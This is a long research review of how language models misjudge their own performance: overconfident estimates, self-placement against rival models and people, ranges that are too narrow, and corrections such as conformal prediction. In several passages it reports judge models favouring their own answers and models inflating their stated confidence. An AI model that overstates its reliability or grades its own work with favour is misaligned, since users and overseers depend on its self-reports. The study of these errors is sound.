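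In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, four AI systems answered 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam and rated their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o got 71 questions wrong and reported high confidence (a rating of 8 or more) in 67 of those answers. The study found a statistically significant link between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy, but the link has little practical value. GPT-4o rated only five answers below 8, and four of them were wrong, so a user who rechecked only those five would miss the other 67 errors.

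### Confidence in one's own answers

Estimates made after the fact have an additional source of error because the model is judging its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026) isolates this effect. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense presented each option from four-option multiple-choice questions as the proposed answer in a conversation, once in the model's own reply and once in the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

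Across six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The increase depended on whether the researchers measured confidence as a percentage, a phrase such as "somewhat high", or the probability that the model gave to the word "true". The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

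Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed all four options in the model's reply, including ones the model would not have picked, so the extra confidence can't come from private knowledge of how it reached the answer. The answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise confidence. Flattery can't be the main cause either, because a model inclined to agree with users would rate their answers higher, and these models rated them lower. The researchers propose that a model treats an answer in its own reply as evidence that it had good reason to give that answer.

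Moving the answer into the user's message reduces the overestimation without removing it. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Confidence fell, but these results don't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because none of the reported measures isolates that ability.

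### Where the overestimation comes from

To make a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then tune it to follow instructions and write replies people prefer, a stage called post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six open models before and after post-training, using the probabilities the models gave each option. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised ECE by 13 points, and the usual chat format added almost 3 more. In the smaller Qwen model, ECE rose from 0.04 before post-training to 0.24 after it.

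This comparison is good evidence that post-training does much of the damage, because each pair of models shares the same first stage. It does not reveal which part of post-training is responsible. The paper reviews several candidates from earlier work:

- **Rewards for sounding sure.** In the usual method of training on human approval, developers build a reward model that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score highly on it. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that these reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct.
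- **Loss of alternatives.** Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training on preferences pushes a model to concentrate its probability on one answer and neglect others that might be right.
- **Rewards for answering.** Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that training favours giving an answer, even a wrong one, over admitting ignorance.

The first explanation accounts for stated overconfidence most directly, because it identifies a reward for what testers measure. The second fits the change in option probabilities better than it fits a stated percentage, which a model produces separately, as text. The third explains why models guess, but a model can guess without overestimating its ability. It could answer every question and still report a 30% chance of being right.

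Post-training also does not fully explain the error. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was about 0.39, compared with about 0.61 for the tuned models in their normal chat format. Both figures are high partly because the models had to rate every option, and three out of four were wrong. Base models also have no training in answering such requests. Even so, the error was large before any training on human approval. One possible source is the text the models learn from. The paper cites a suggestion by Xiong and colleagues (2024) that models imitate the way people express certainty, which would pass on a human habit of overstatement.

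None of this explains the differences between companies' models. Every chatbot in these studies had some form of post-training, yet Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated itself on a quiz where ChatGPT-4o overestimated itself by more than three questions. Details of the companies' training probably matter, but we cannot identify which ones by comparing finished products.

### Correcting the level and improving discrimination

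An operator who knows a model's record can correct average overestimation without changing the model. If its estimates have averaged 20 points too high on similar tasks, the operator can subtract 20 points from each, though this doesn't change AUROC. In the companion post, Barkan and colleagues simulated a similar correction by using each model's actual results to set its cut-off for accepting tasks. The models then chose tasks better than chance, which they had not done with their uncorrected estimates, but still far worse than a model with perfect self-knowledge would.

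The correction also has to come from similar tasks. Subtracting Sonnet 3.5's error on coding problems would have made its estimates on the trivia quiz worse, because those were already too low.

Prompts can reduce overestimation when no such record exists. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* found that agents tended to be best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in the finished work. Like the switch from the model's reply to the user's message, this encourages the model to treat the work as something to criticise. Some overconfidence remained, and the paper warns against using the prompt as a reason to remove human oversight.

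Training may improve discrimination by teaching the model to use information that its current estimates leave out. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where chores are done through text commands. The agent made several attempts at each task and stated its confidence at every step. A scoring rule then rewarded it for confidence that matched the outcome of the attempt. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, AUROC in the early steps improved, and the agent completed tasks as successfully as before.

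This result fits the view that models overestimate themselves partly because ordinary training does not reward accurate estimates, although correcting the error through training does not prove what caused it. Hathidara also separated two kinds of discrimination that a single AUROC combines. From the first step, the trained agent could identify which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Most of the improvement therefore came from identifying tasks that were too hard, and such an agent would still give little warning before failing a task it can usually do.

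## Errors about standing relative to other systems

To judge its standing, a model needs to know which systems it is being compared with, and to estimate both its own score and theirs on the same test. If both estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel and the comparison is still accurate.

The table shows how much a model's error about its relative standing depends on the reference group. The example is an imaginary model that expects to score 75 on a test but scores 60.

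| Reference group | Their actual score | Model's estimate of it | Model's actual lead | Lead it expected | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor | 50 | 65 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| A current rival | 70 | 70 | −10 | +5 | +15 |
| The median person | 35 | 60 | +25 | +15 | −10 |
| Experts | 80 | 90 | −20 | −15 | +5 |

The model overestimates its own score by 15 points in every row, but it predicts its lead over its predecessor exactly and gets the order wrong only against the current rival. It underestimates its lead over the median person, though it correctly expects to score higher. A claim that a model "overplaces itself" therefore means little unless the tester names the comparison group.

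A model also has more information about some groups than others. Its training data end before its release, so they may contain plenty of results for people and older models but little or nothing about the model itself or its newest competitors. A label such as "other AI models" is also vague, because it could mean the best current systems or chatbots from several years ago.

### What models know about one another

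Models can forecast other models' scores only roughly. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, GPT-5's forecasts of benchmark results from after its training cutoff were off by 14.8 points on average. Leading models' scores often differ by less than that. The errors would matter less for judging relative standing if they came from misjudging a test's difficulty, because that would shift the forecasts for every model in the same direction.

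Moore and Healy's explanation of human placement errors assumes that people know more about themselves than about others. This may not hold for language models. *Generalized Correctness Models* had five models predict whether answers from each of five models were correct, and found no consistent advantage when a model judged its own answers. If a model applies the same estimate of ability to itself and every other model, it will expect to perform as well as they do. A strong model would then underplace itself, and a weak one would overplace itself.

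Researchers still dispute whether models have special knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Critics reply that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself.

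More recent evidence mostly supports the critics. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own results on nine evaluations and also the results of "capable AI agents in general". When the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual results. Their predictions about AI agents in general correlated with those same results just as well, at 0.28.

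Most of these evaluations concern behaviour, such as giving in to a user who disagrees, but one measured ability. On that one, the models predicted higher scores for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". This comes close to directly measuring placement in recent models, but it doesn't establish an error. AI agents in general have no score to check against, and some of the twelve models may be better than whatever group they used for comparison. Blandfort and Pawar also added this comparison after they had seen the test results.

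### When most of a group can rate itself above average

Psychologists have often looked for overplacement by asking people how they compare with others and counting how many claim to be above average. In a 1981 study by Svenson, 82.5% of the American participants placed their driving skill in the top 30%. Benoît and Dubra (2008) argued in *Overconfidence?* that it is not necessarily a mistake for most people to rate themselves above the median.

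*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives an example of how most people can be right to rate themselves above average. Suppose that a third of drivers are poor, a third are average and a third are good, and that their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and 0%. At first, none of them knows which type they are. By the end of the period, 60% of drivers have had no accident. Each of these drivers can work out that they have a 5/9 chance of being good, a 3/9 chance of being average and a 1/9 chance of being poor, so they are right to rate themselves above average.

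A proper test therefore has to ask people how likely they think it is that they belong to a particular part of the group. Benoît and colleagues derive three conditions that rational answers must meet:

- If a share *x* of the group give themselves at least a probability *q* of being in the top share *y*, then *q* × *x* cannot exceed *y*. Almost everyone can therefore think it slightly more likely than not that they are in the top half.
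- Among the people who give themselves that probability, at least a share *q* should turn out to be in the top *y*.
- Across the whole group, the average stated probability of being in the top *y* must equal *y*. The drivers meet this condition, because 60% of them see a 5/9 chance of being in the top third and the other 40% see no chance, which averages to one third.

Benoît and colleagues then tested people on easy quizzes. In their first experiment, 74% of 129 participants preferred a bet on finishing in the top half to a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. This satisfies the first condition, even though it looks overconfident. The first condition was also met when 52% preferred a bet on finishing in the top 30%, since up to 60% could rationally do so. However, only 33% of those who chose this second bet finished in the top 30%, when at least half should have. In the second experiment,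 74 students gave themselves an average 67.2% chance of finishing in the top half, well above the 50% that the third condition requires.

An earlier version of the research, *A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008), applied only the first condition to the first experiment and found no evidence of overconfidence. The stricter tests showed that people did overplace themselves on these quizzes, although the journal version of the later paper (2015) rules out only rational participants "who care only about money". Someone who enjoys betting on themselves could produce the same results without any mistaken belief.

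Similarly, if most language models in a group rate themselves above average, this does not prove that any of them is mistaken. To detect an error, a tester has to get a probability of success from every model and compare the average with the share of models that can succeed, or run the models and check how often the confident ones are right.

### Debates that both sides expect to win

This check is simple in a contest with one winner, because the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 three-round debates on six policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. After each speech, the model that wrote it privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100.

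Before seeing the other side's case, debaters put their own chance of winning at 72.9% on average, when 50% would be rational. By the last round, the average had risen to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning.

In a single debate, two debaters with different information can both have good reason to expect a win, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling this last result logically impossible. Across all 60 debates, however, the claims cannot be well calibrated. Both sides were this confident in 37 debates, so only 37 of those 74 claims came true. Even if one side in each of the other 23 debates had also made such a claim and won, only 60 of 97 claims (62%) would have come true.

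This conclusion doesn't depend on who won the debates, which the researchers could not reliably determine. Their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The study therefore shows that the models were overconfident as a group, but not how far any one model misjudged its standing, since a model that gave itself a 75% chance of winning may have been right.

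It is also unclear whether the models based their bets on a comparison of abilities. The researchers repeated the debates with each model facing an identical copy of itself and changed what they told the model about its opponent.

| What the model was told | First bet | Last bet |
|---|---|---|
| Its opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| It had exactly a 50% chance of winning | 50.0% | 57.1% |
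| Its opponent was highly skilled | 63.9% | about 71% |

The first bets barely changed when the models expected to face a highly skilled debater, which suggests that the bets didn't reflect a comparison with the opponent. They fell to 50% when the researchers supplied that number, but the models may only have been repeating it.

The models may instead have tended to choose numbers around 70, which Prasad and Nguyen note is roughly what people mean by "probably". The bets varied little, which fits this explanation. College debaters in an earlier study expected to win 65% of the time on average, but their estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models. The models' confidence also had no detectable relationship to their size or benchmark performance. The highest average first bet, 79%, came from a small 14-billion-parameter model.

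The timing of the bets offers another explanation. In each round, a model bet just after writing its speech and before seeing its opponent's, so it had always read one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. A good forecaster would allow for the missing reply, but the models may not have. When they were asked to consider why their opponent could win, their confidence rose by 3 points instead of about 10.

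Finally, the prompt told models to think of their bets as dollar amounts, which need not match probabilities. At even odds, a gambler seeking only to maximise expected winnings would stake the full $100 at any chance above 50%. These explanations don't make the bets more reliable, but they weaken the case that the models believed they were better debaters than their opponents.

### Why a persona is a poor substitute for a rival

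In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu and colleagues tried to measure placement directly in Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in 2024. They told each model to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how many of ten questions such a person could answer correctly. The models gave higher estimates for experts and lower ones for laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same in every role.

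In Moore and Healy's terms, the models underplaced themselves relative to experts and overplaced themselves relative to laymen. The paper calls these results "overplacement" and "underplacement" respectively, because its score has the opposite sign from Moore and Healy's.

Even with the signs corrected, the scores do not measure how accurately a model places itself relative to real people. The layman's "actual" score is the model's own score while playing a layman, and telling a model to act as a layman does not remove its knowledge of physics. Suppose a model gets 7 questions right both as itself and in the role, and predicts 8 for itself and 3 for a layman. The calculation gives an overplacement of 5 questions because the simulated layman also scored 7. If real laymen score 3, the model's prediction for them was correct, and its overplacement is 1 question.

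The experiment shows that a label changes a model's estimate of someone else's score. It cannot show whether the new estimate is accurate, because no experts, laymen or randomly chosen people took the test. The same objection would apply to an experiment that had a model play a rival system.

### Models that grade themselves and their rivals

There is very little direct evidence on how AI systems judge their standing relative to each other. None of these studies has a model predict its own score and the scores of named rivals on the same test, and then runs all of them. The closest substitute is evidence from models that grade answers, including their own. Models make these judgments after the fact, so the grades show only indirectly how a model ranks itself against others.

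*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about literature and language. Human graders and GPT-5.6 Sol both marked the answers. The table gives the top three models' scores as percentages.

| Model | Human graders | GPT-5.6 Sol as grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3 | 62.0 | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 52.9 | −11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9 | 56.0 | −3.9 |

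If the human marks are right, Sol underestimated its own work by 3.9 points but still overplaced itself, because it underestimated its rivals' work by much more. It placed itself 3.1 points ahead of Gemini, while the human marks placed it 4.5 points behind, an overplacement of 7.6 points. The cause may be favouritism, or Sol may apply a standard that its own answers happen to meet better. Marks from a third model would help to separate the two explanations.

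Not all models overplace themselves in this way. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five open models choose between their own answers and other models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, using only pairs in which exactly one answer was right. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of these pairs, but its answer was right in 66%. The stronger models overestimated their win rates, while the weaker ones underestimated theirs.

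Part of this error arises because a judge model that has chosen the wrong option tends to prefer an answer that defends that option, whoever wrote the answer. But the judge also seems to be influenced by recognising its own writing. Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), which had models assess the risk posed by merchants, appears to find the reverse pattern, in which models whose work was weaker scored themselves more generously. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave their own work lower scores than other models gave it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 gave theirs higher scores. The two findings don't directly conflict, because comparing a model's own scores with those from other models measures overestimation. A strict grader may mark down everyone's work,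 including its own, without misjudging its rank.

Whether a model appears to overrate or underrate itself also depends on who judges its work. GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points below the average score from other models, but almost exactly the same as human experts did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet underrated itself by 0.31 points compared with the other models' average, but overrated itself by 0.20 compared with the experts' score.

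Separate self-estimates can't replace asking models to compare themselves with each other. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages and found that weaker models overestimated their performance more than stronger ones did. Comparing the models by their own estimates would therefore have understated the differences between them and might have put some in the wrong order.

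### Comparisons with people

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game to infer how models judge their relative standing. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects opponents to choose at random should pick about 33, and one who expects opponents to reason this way and pick 33 should pick about 22. If all players are perfectly rational and know that the others are too, they all pick 0.

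Kim gave this game to 28 models available in October 2025 and told them they were playing against humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Twenty-one of the models clearly guessed differently depending on whether their opponents were human, typically choosing 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

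The models clearly expected humans to reason less deeply, and they may have been right. A guess of 20 is best if the average is 30, and Kim reports that people most often guess between about 22 and 33. The same models may have overrated other AIs. A guess of 0 is best only if everyone else also picks 0, yet five of the 28 models typically guessed between 10 and 50 against AI opponents.

The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is much weaker. Average guesses fell by only about one point when the opponents changed from "other AI models" to "AI models like you", and 12 of the 21 models already had a typical guess of 0, so theirs could not fall. A model could also guess lower without ranking itself higher, because it expects similar models to reason exactly as it does and make the same guess, even if it thinks they are no better than other AIs.

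## Errors about the precision of self-predictions

A model that predicts its scores correctly on average may still not know how far off a single prediction is likely to be. Self-predictions are precise if they give narrow ranges that contain the model's score as often as claimed. For example, a model's 90% ranges are precise if they are 8 points wide and nine in ten of them contain its score. Another model's ranges might have to be 40 points wide to contain its score equally often. Those predictions are less useful, but the model does not misjudge their precision.

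Most studies of language models' range estimates use questions about facts in the world, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. A model can also give a range for its own performance, such as how many of 500 estimation questions it will get right. A model that knows very little about pennies could still predict accurately how badly it would do on questions about them.

A model that gives 99% ranges for 500 facts indirectly estimates its own performance, because it implies that about 495 of the ranges will contain the true value. A tester can compare this estimate with the actual count. But the ranges for the facts don't show what range the model would put around the estimate of 495.

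### Ranges for facts about the world

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested the ranges that models give for factual quantities, using FermiEval, a set of Science Olympiad questions that call for a rough estimate. Each answer is a whole-number power of ten, such as 10^11 for the weight in pounds of all the ants on Earth. The researchers asked each model for a range from 10^L to 10^U, where L and U are whole numbers, at confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. They used 500 questions to develop corrections and another 500 for testing.

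The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok, which the paper identifies as Grok-3-mini in one place and as a non-reasoning Grok 4 Fast in another. These models were small and cheap even by the standards of October 2025, and the prompt told them to keep their replies short, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Requesting a higher confidence level barely changed this rate. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer.

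| Level requested | Ranges the model stated | Ranges built from its word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, Epstein and colleagues asked the model for a single whole number and looked up the probability it gave each candidate. They collected the most probable numbers until their probabilities added up to the requested level, and used the lowest and highest of these as the ends of the range.

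Some of the misses may come from errors in the answer key. The paper's first example gives 10^13 as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so the true number is about 3 × 10^14. A model that gave a narrow range around the true number would be marked wrong. Errors in the key could also keep coverage flat across confidence levels, because no sensible range would contain the wrong answers. But these errors cannot explain most of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall, because the ranges built from its word probabilities contained up to 90% of the same answers.

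Reasoning models did much better on a different task. In LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, a model is given a person's sex and current age and guesses the age at which they will die. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from official life tables. Five reasoning models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 53.5% confidence when the correct figure was 54.2%. Six chat models averaged 66.5% when the correct figure was 52.8%.

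Both groups guessed ages almost as well as possible, since the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%. The chat models' excess confidence therefore came mainly from overprecision, which here means treating lifespans as more predictable than they are. The reasoning models' close match is an average, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

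### Scoring a range

A range from 10^−100 to 10^100 would contain every answer in FermiEval, so Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler interval score, which penalises both width and misses:

**Interval score** = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the answer

Here α is the allowed chance that the range misses the answer, so it is 0.1 for a 90% range and 0.01 for a 99% range. The distance is zero if the range contains the answer, and lower scores are better. FermiEval measures width and distance in powers of ten. Suppose a model gives a range from 10^11 to 10^13 and the answer is 10^14. The width is 2 and the distance is 1, so the score is 2 + 20 = 22 for a 90% range and 2 + 200 = 202 for a 99% range. A range from 10^9 to 10^16 would score 7 at either level.

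A model gets the best expected score by giving an honest range. Raising the upper end by one power of ten always adds 1 penalty point, but it removes 2 ÷ α penalty points if the answer lies beyond the new end. This is worthwhile if the chance of such an answer is more than α ÷ 2. The same holds for the lower end, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

GPT-4o-mini's average score at the 99% level was about 238. Nearly all of this must come from misses, unless its ranges were extremely wide. It missed 36% of the answers, and those answers were on average roughly three powers of ten (a factor of a thousand) outside its ranges. A few enormous errors could account for much of that average.

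### Correcting ranges with past errors

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past misses to set how much to widen its future ranges.

1. The model gives ranges for the 500 questions set aside for this purpose.
2. For each question, the tester measures how far the answer lies outside the range. If the answer is inside, the tester records the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
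3. The tester sorts the 500 distances from smallest to largest and picks the one at position (1 − α) × 501, rounded up. For 99% ranges this is the 496th.
4. The tester moves both ends of every new range outwards by that distance.

If the 496th distance were 5, a range from 10^11 to 10^13 would become 10^6 to 10^18. The method works because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions in the sorted list, so its distance has a 496 in 501 chance, or 99%, of being no larger than the 496th distance.

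After this correction, all three models' ranges contained the answer about as often as requested. Their average interval scores fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. This improvement comes from the answer key, and the models' own estimates of their uncertainty are no better than before. Because the correction adds the same amount to every range, it can make ranges for easy questions much too wide and leave those for hard questions too narrow, even when 99% of all ranges contain the answer.

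An operator could use the same method to correct a model's forecasts of its own test scores, with past tests instead of past questions. Preferably, the operator would first remove the model's average error. The formula in the third step requires at least 9 past tests for a 90% range and 99 for a 99% range. As with corrections for overestimation, the past tests must resemble the new one.

### Why higher confidence levels didn't produce better coverage

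Under the "perception tunnel" hypothesis proposed by Epstein and colleagues, a model has a reasonable overall probability distribution over possible answers, but on each request it considers only a random slice of that distribution and treats the slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range will contain the answer 0.90 × 65% = 58.5% of the time, and a 99% range will contain it 64.4% of the time. Coverage cannot exceed 65%, whatever confidence level is requested.

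This roughly fits GPT-4o-mini, whose coverage was 63%, 59% and 64% at the three levels in the table. With 500 questions, chance typically moves such figures by about 2 points. The ranges built from word probabilities had better coverage, which also suggests that the model had information about other possible answers that its stated ranges left out.

One possible cause is the model's own reasoning. A model estimating the number of pennies writes out one chain of assumptions, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Another attempt might start from different assumptions and reach a different number. Epstein and colleagues suggest that sampling several chains of reasoning would restore some of the lost uncertainty.

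A simpler explanation is that the models give ranges of a habitual width, largely regardless of the confidence level requested. Repeating the same question many times could help distinguish the two explanations. If the slice hypothesis is right, the ends of the range should move as the model considers different slices. Epstein and colleagues prove that a tester could then recover a correct 99% range by taking the value that only 0.5% of the lower ends fall below and the value that only 0.5% of the upper ends exceed. If the model just puts a habitual width around a stable guess, the combined range would still be too narrow. The paper reports no such experiment.

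### Why item confidences don't determine the range for a total

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and knows it. The model should expect a score of 70, but the right range around that score depends on whether its errors tend to occur together. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is:

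**Variance** = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of questions and p is the chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is 21 × 10.9 = 228.9 and the standard deviation is about 15.1 points.

With a weak correlation of 0.1, getting one question right raises the chance of getting another right from 70% to 73%. But the test's 100 questions form 4,950 pairs, and these small effects add up. A range from 62 to 78 would contain the score more than 90% of the time if errors were independent, but only about 40% of the time with this correlation. A model that ignores shared causes of failure is therefore overprecise about its total score, even if its confidence in individual answers is calibrated.

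In an extreme case of a shared cause, a model might need a software tool for every question, and get them all right if the tool works and all wrong if it doesn't. If the tool works 70% of the time, 70% is a calibrated confidence for each question, but the model can only score 0% or 100%.

A longer test helps little when errors are correlated. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 percentage points if errors are independent, but only to 14.6 if the correlation between them is 0.1.

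The effect on relative standing can be the opposite, because a cause of failure may affect rival models too. Suppose two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a standard deviation of 15.1 points. The standard deviation of the gap between them is then 6.8 points. A model that treated the two scores as independent would calculate 21.4 points, so it would be underprecise about its lead. The same model could be overprecise about its own score if it also treated its errors on different questions as independent.

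### Variation between repeated runs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows that current models' errors do occur together. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into 136 families of four closely related questions and tested 18 models. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

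The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, but passed an average of 85.8% of families under the strictest measure. A model's claim that it can solve a problem may therefore be true if it needs to succeed once in four attempts but false if it must succeed four times in a row.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70) and failed about 41 of the 136. It actually failed about 10, because its errors were concentrated in a few families. Visual mistakes are a likely shared cause, since they accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark.

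If Astra had forecast its family score by multiplying its single-answer success rate, the forecast would have been about 22 points too low. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if small errors compound. This can happen on long tasks, but multiplication will exaggerate the risk if the errors are as concentrated as Astra's.

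Concentrated errors can also make the range a model should give narrower or wider, depending on what it is forecasting. If a model repeats the same test and always fails the same few questions, its score will hardly change between runs. On a new test with different families, its score could vary more than independent errors would suggest, because it may fail several questions in each difficult family. Rojas reports that the benchmark's confidence intervals come from resampling whole families 10,000 times. This accounts for errors that occur together within a family, which resampling individual questions would not do.

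These results show how much models' performance varies, but the benchmark does not collect forecasts, so it cannot show whether models can predict that variation. Models are also unusually likely to get these questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that agents often fail to repeat their successes and that the computing resources they use vary widely from run to run. A self-prediction for a long task may therefore need one range for the quality of the result and another for the resources used.

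### Testing models' ranges for their own scores

No published study appears to ask language models for ranges around their own test scores and check how often those ranges contain the actual score. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* adopted Moore and Healy's measures of estimation and placement but did not measure precision. FermiEval and LifeEval give some reason to suspect overprecision, at least in weaker models, but both concern facts about the world rather than the models' own scores.

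*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) may provide better evidence. Don Moore, who co-wrote the original work on the three errors, plans to collect whole belief distributions from people and language models, as he and Healy did with people. He posted the plan on 30 April 2026 on a website where researchers collect predictions of study results, and the prediction survey closed on 5 June. The results do not seem to have appeared yet, and the short public description does not specify whether the distributions will concern facts or respondents' own scores.

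Moore will measure the width of each distribution by its mean absolute deviation, the average distance of possible outcomes from the centre. Suppose a model gives itself a 25% chance of scoring 6, a 50% chance of scoring 7 and a 25% chance of scoring 8. The mean absolute deviation is 0.5 points. If scores from 5 to 9 are equally likely, the true distribution has a mean absolute deviation of 1.2 points. The model's distribution is narrower than the true one, so Moore would classify it as overprecise.

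A model's true score distribution is easier to estimate than a person's, because a tester can run the model on the same test many times without it remembering earlier attempts. But those runs capture only part of the uncertainty that a good forecast should include. A model that scores between 64 and 66 on every run might still have had good reason to forecast a range of 50 to 80 if it didn't know beforehand how hard the questions would be. A forecast that is consistently narrower than the spread of repeated runs is therefore overprecise, but a wider one is not necessarily underprecise.

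## Whether models show the hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is the tendency to overestimate performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. The language models that researchers have tested show it, strongly in most chat models and more weakly in reasoning models. Difficulty has the opposite effect on how people rank themselves compared with others. They tend to underplace themselves on hard tests and overplace themselves on easy ones. Nobody has properly tested whether models do the same, and there are reasons to expect a different result.

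### How noisy information produces both errors

Moore and Healy explain the pattern with a model of someone who has finished a quiz but hasn't seen the results. Her score is X = S + L, where S is the average score on the quiz and L is the amount by which she beats or misses that average. Before the quiz, she expects the average to be m and her own score to match it. Her uncertainty has variance vS for S and vL for L. Taking the quiz gives her an impression of her own score, Y = X + E, where E is an error with variance vE.

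If her impression is better than she expected, the quiz may have been easy, she may have done unusually well, or the impression may be wrong. When all the distributions are normal, Bayes's rule for updating beliefs divides the surprise among these causes in proportion to their variances. Her own score contains both S and L, but another person's score shares only S with hers. Her best estimates are therefore:

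**Own score** = m + [(vS + vL) ÷ (vS + vL + vE)] × (Y − m)

**Another person's score** = m + [vS ÷ (vS + vL + vE)] × (Y − m)

Both fractions are below 1, so both estimates are regressive, meaning they fall between her prior expectation, m, and her impression. The fraction for another person is smaller, so her estimate of that person stays closer to m.

The formula printed in Moore and Healy's paper gives a different weight for one's own score. It puts a weight of (vL + vE) ÷ (vS + vL + vE) on the prior expectation, so the impression gets the weight that is correct for estimating another person's score. If the impression contains no error (vE = 0), she should believe it completely, as Moore and Healy point out, but the printed formula would still pull her estimate towards m. This mistake doesn't affect their predictions, which depend only on the estimate falling between the prior expectation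 and the true score.

Suppose she expects an average of 5 out of 10 and the variances are vS = 4, vL = 1 and vE = 3. Her impression then gets a weight of 5/8 when she estimates her own score and 4/8 when she estimates someone else's. The table shows her average estimates when everyone gets the same score and her impression is correct on average.

| Everyone's score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
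|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (easy quiz) | 7.5 | 7 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 (hard quiz) | 2.5 | 3 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

She makes all four errors without vanity or carelessness. Her estimates are the best she could make from what she knows, and the errors would cancel out over many quizzes of the difficulty she expected.

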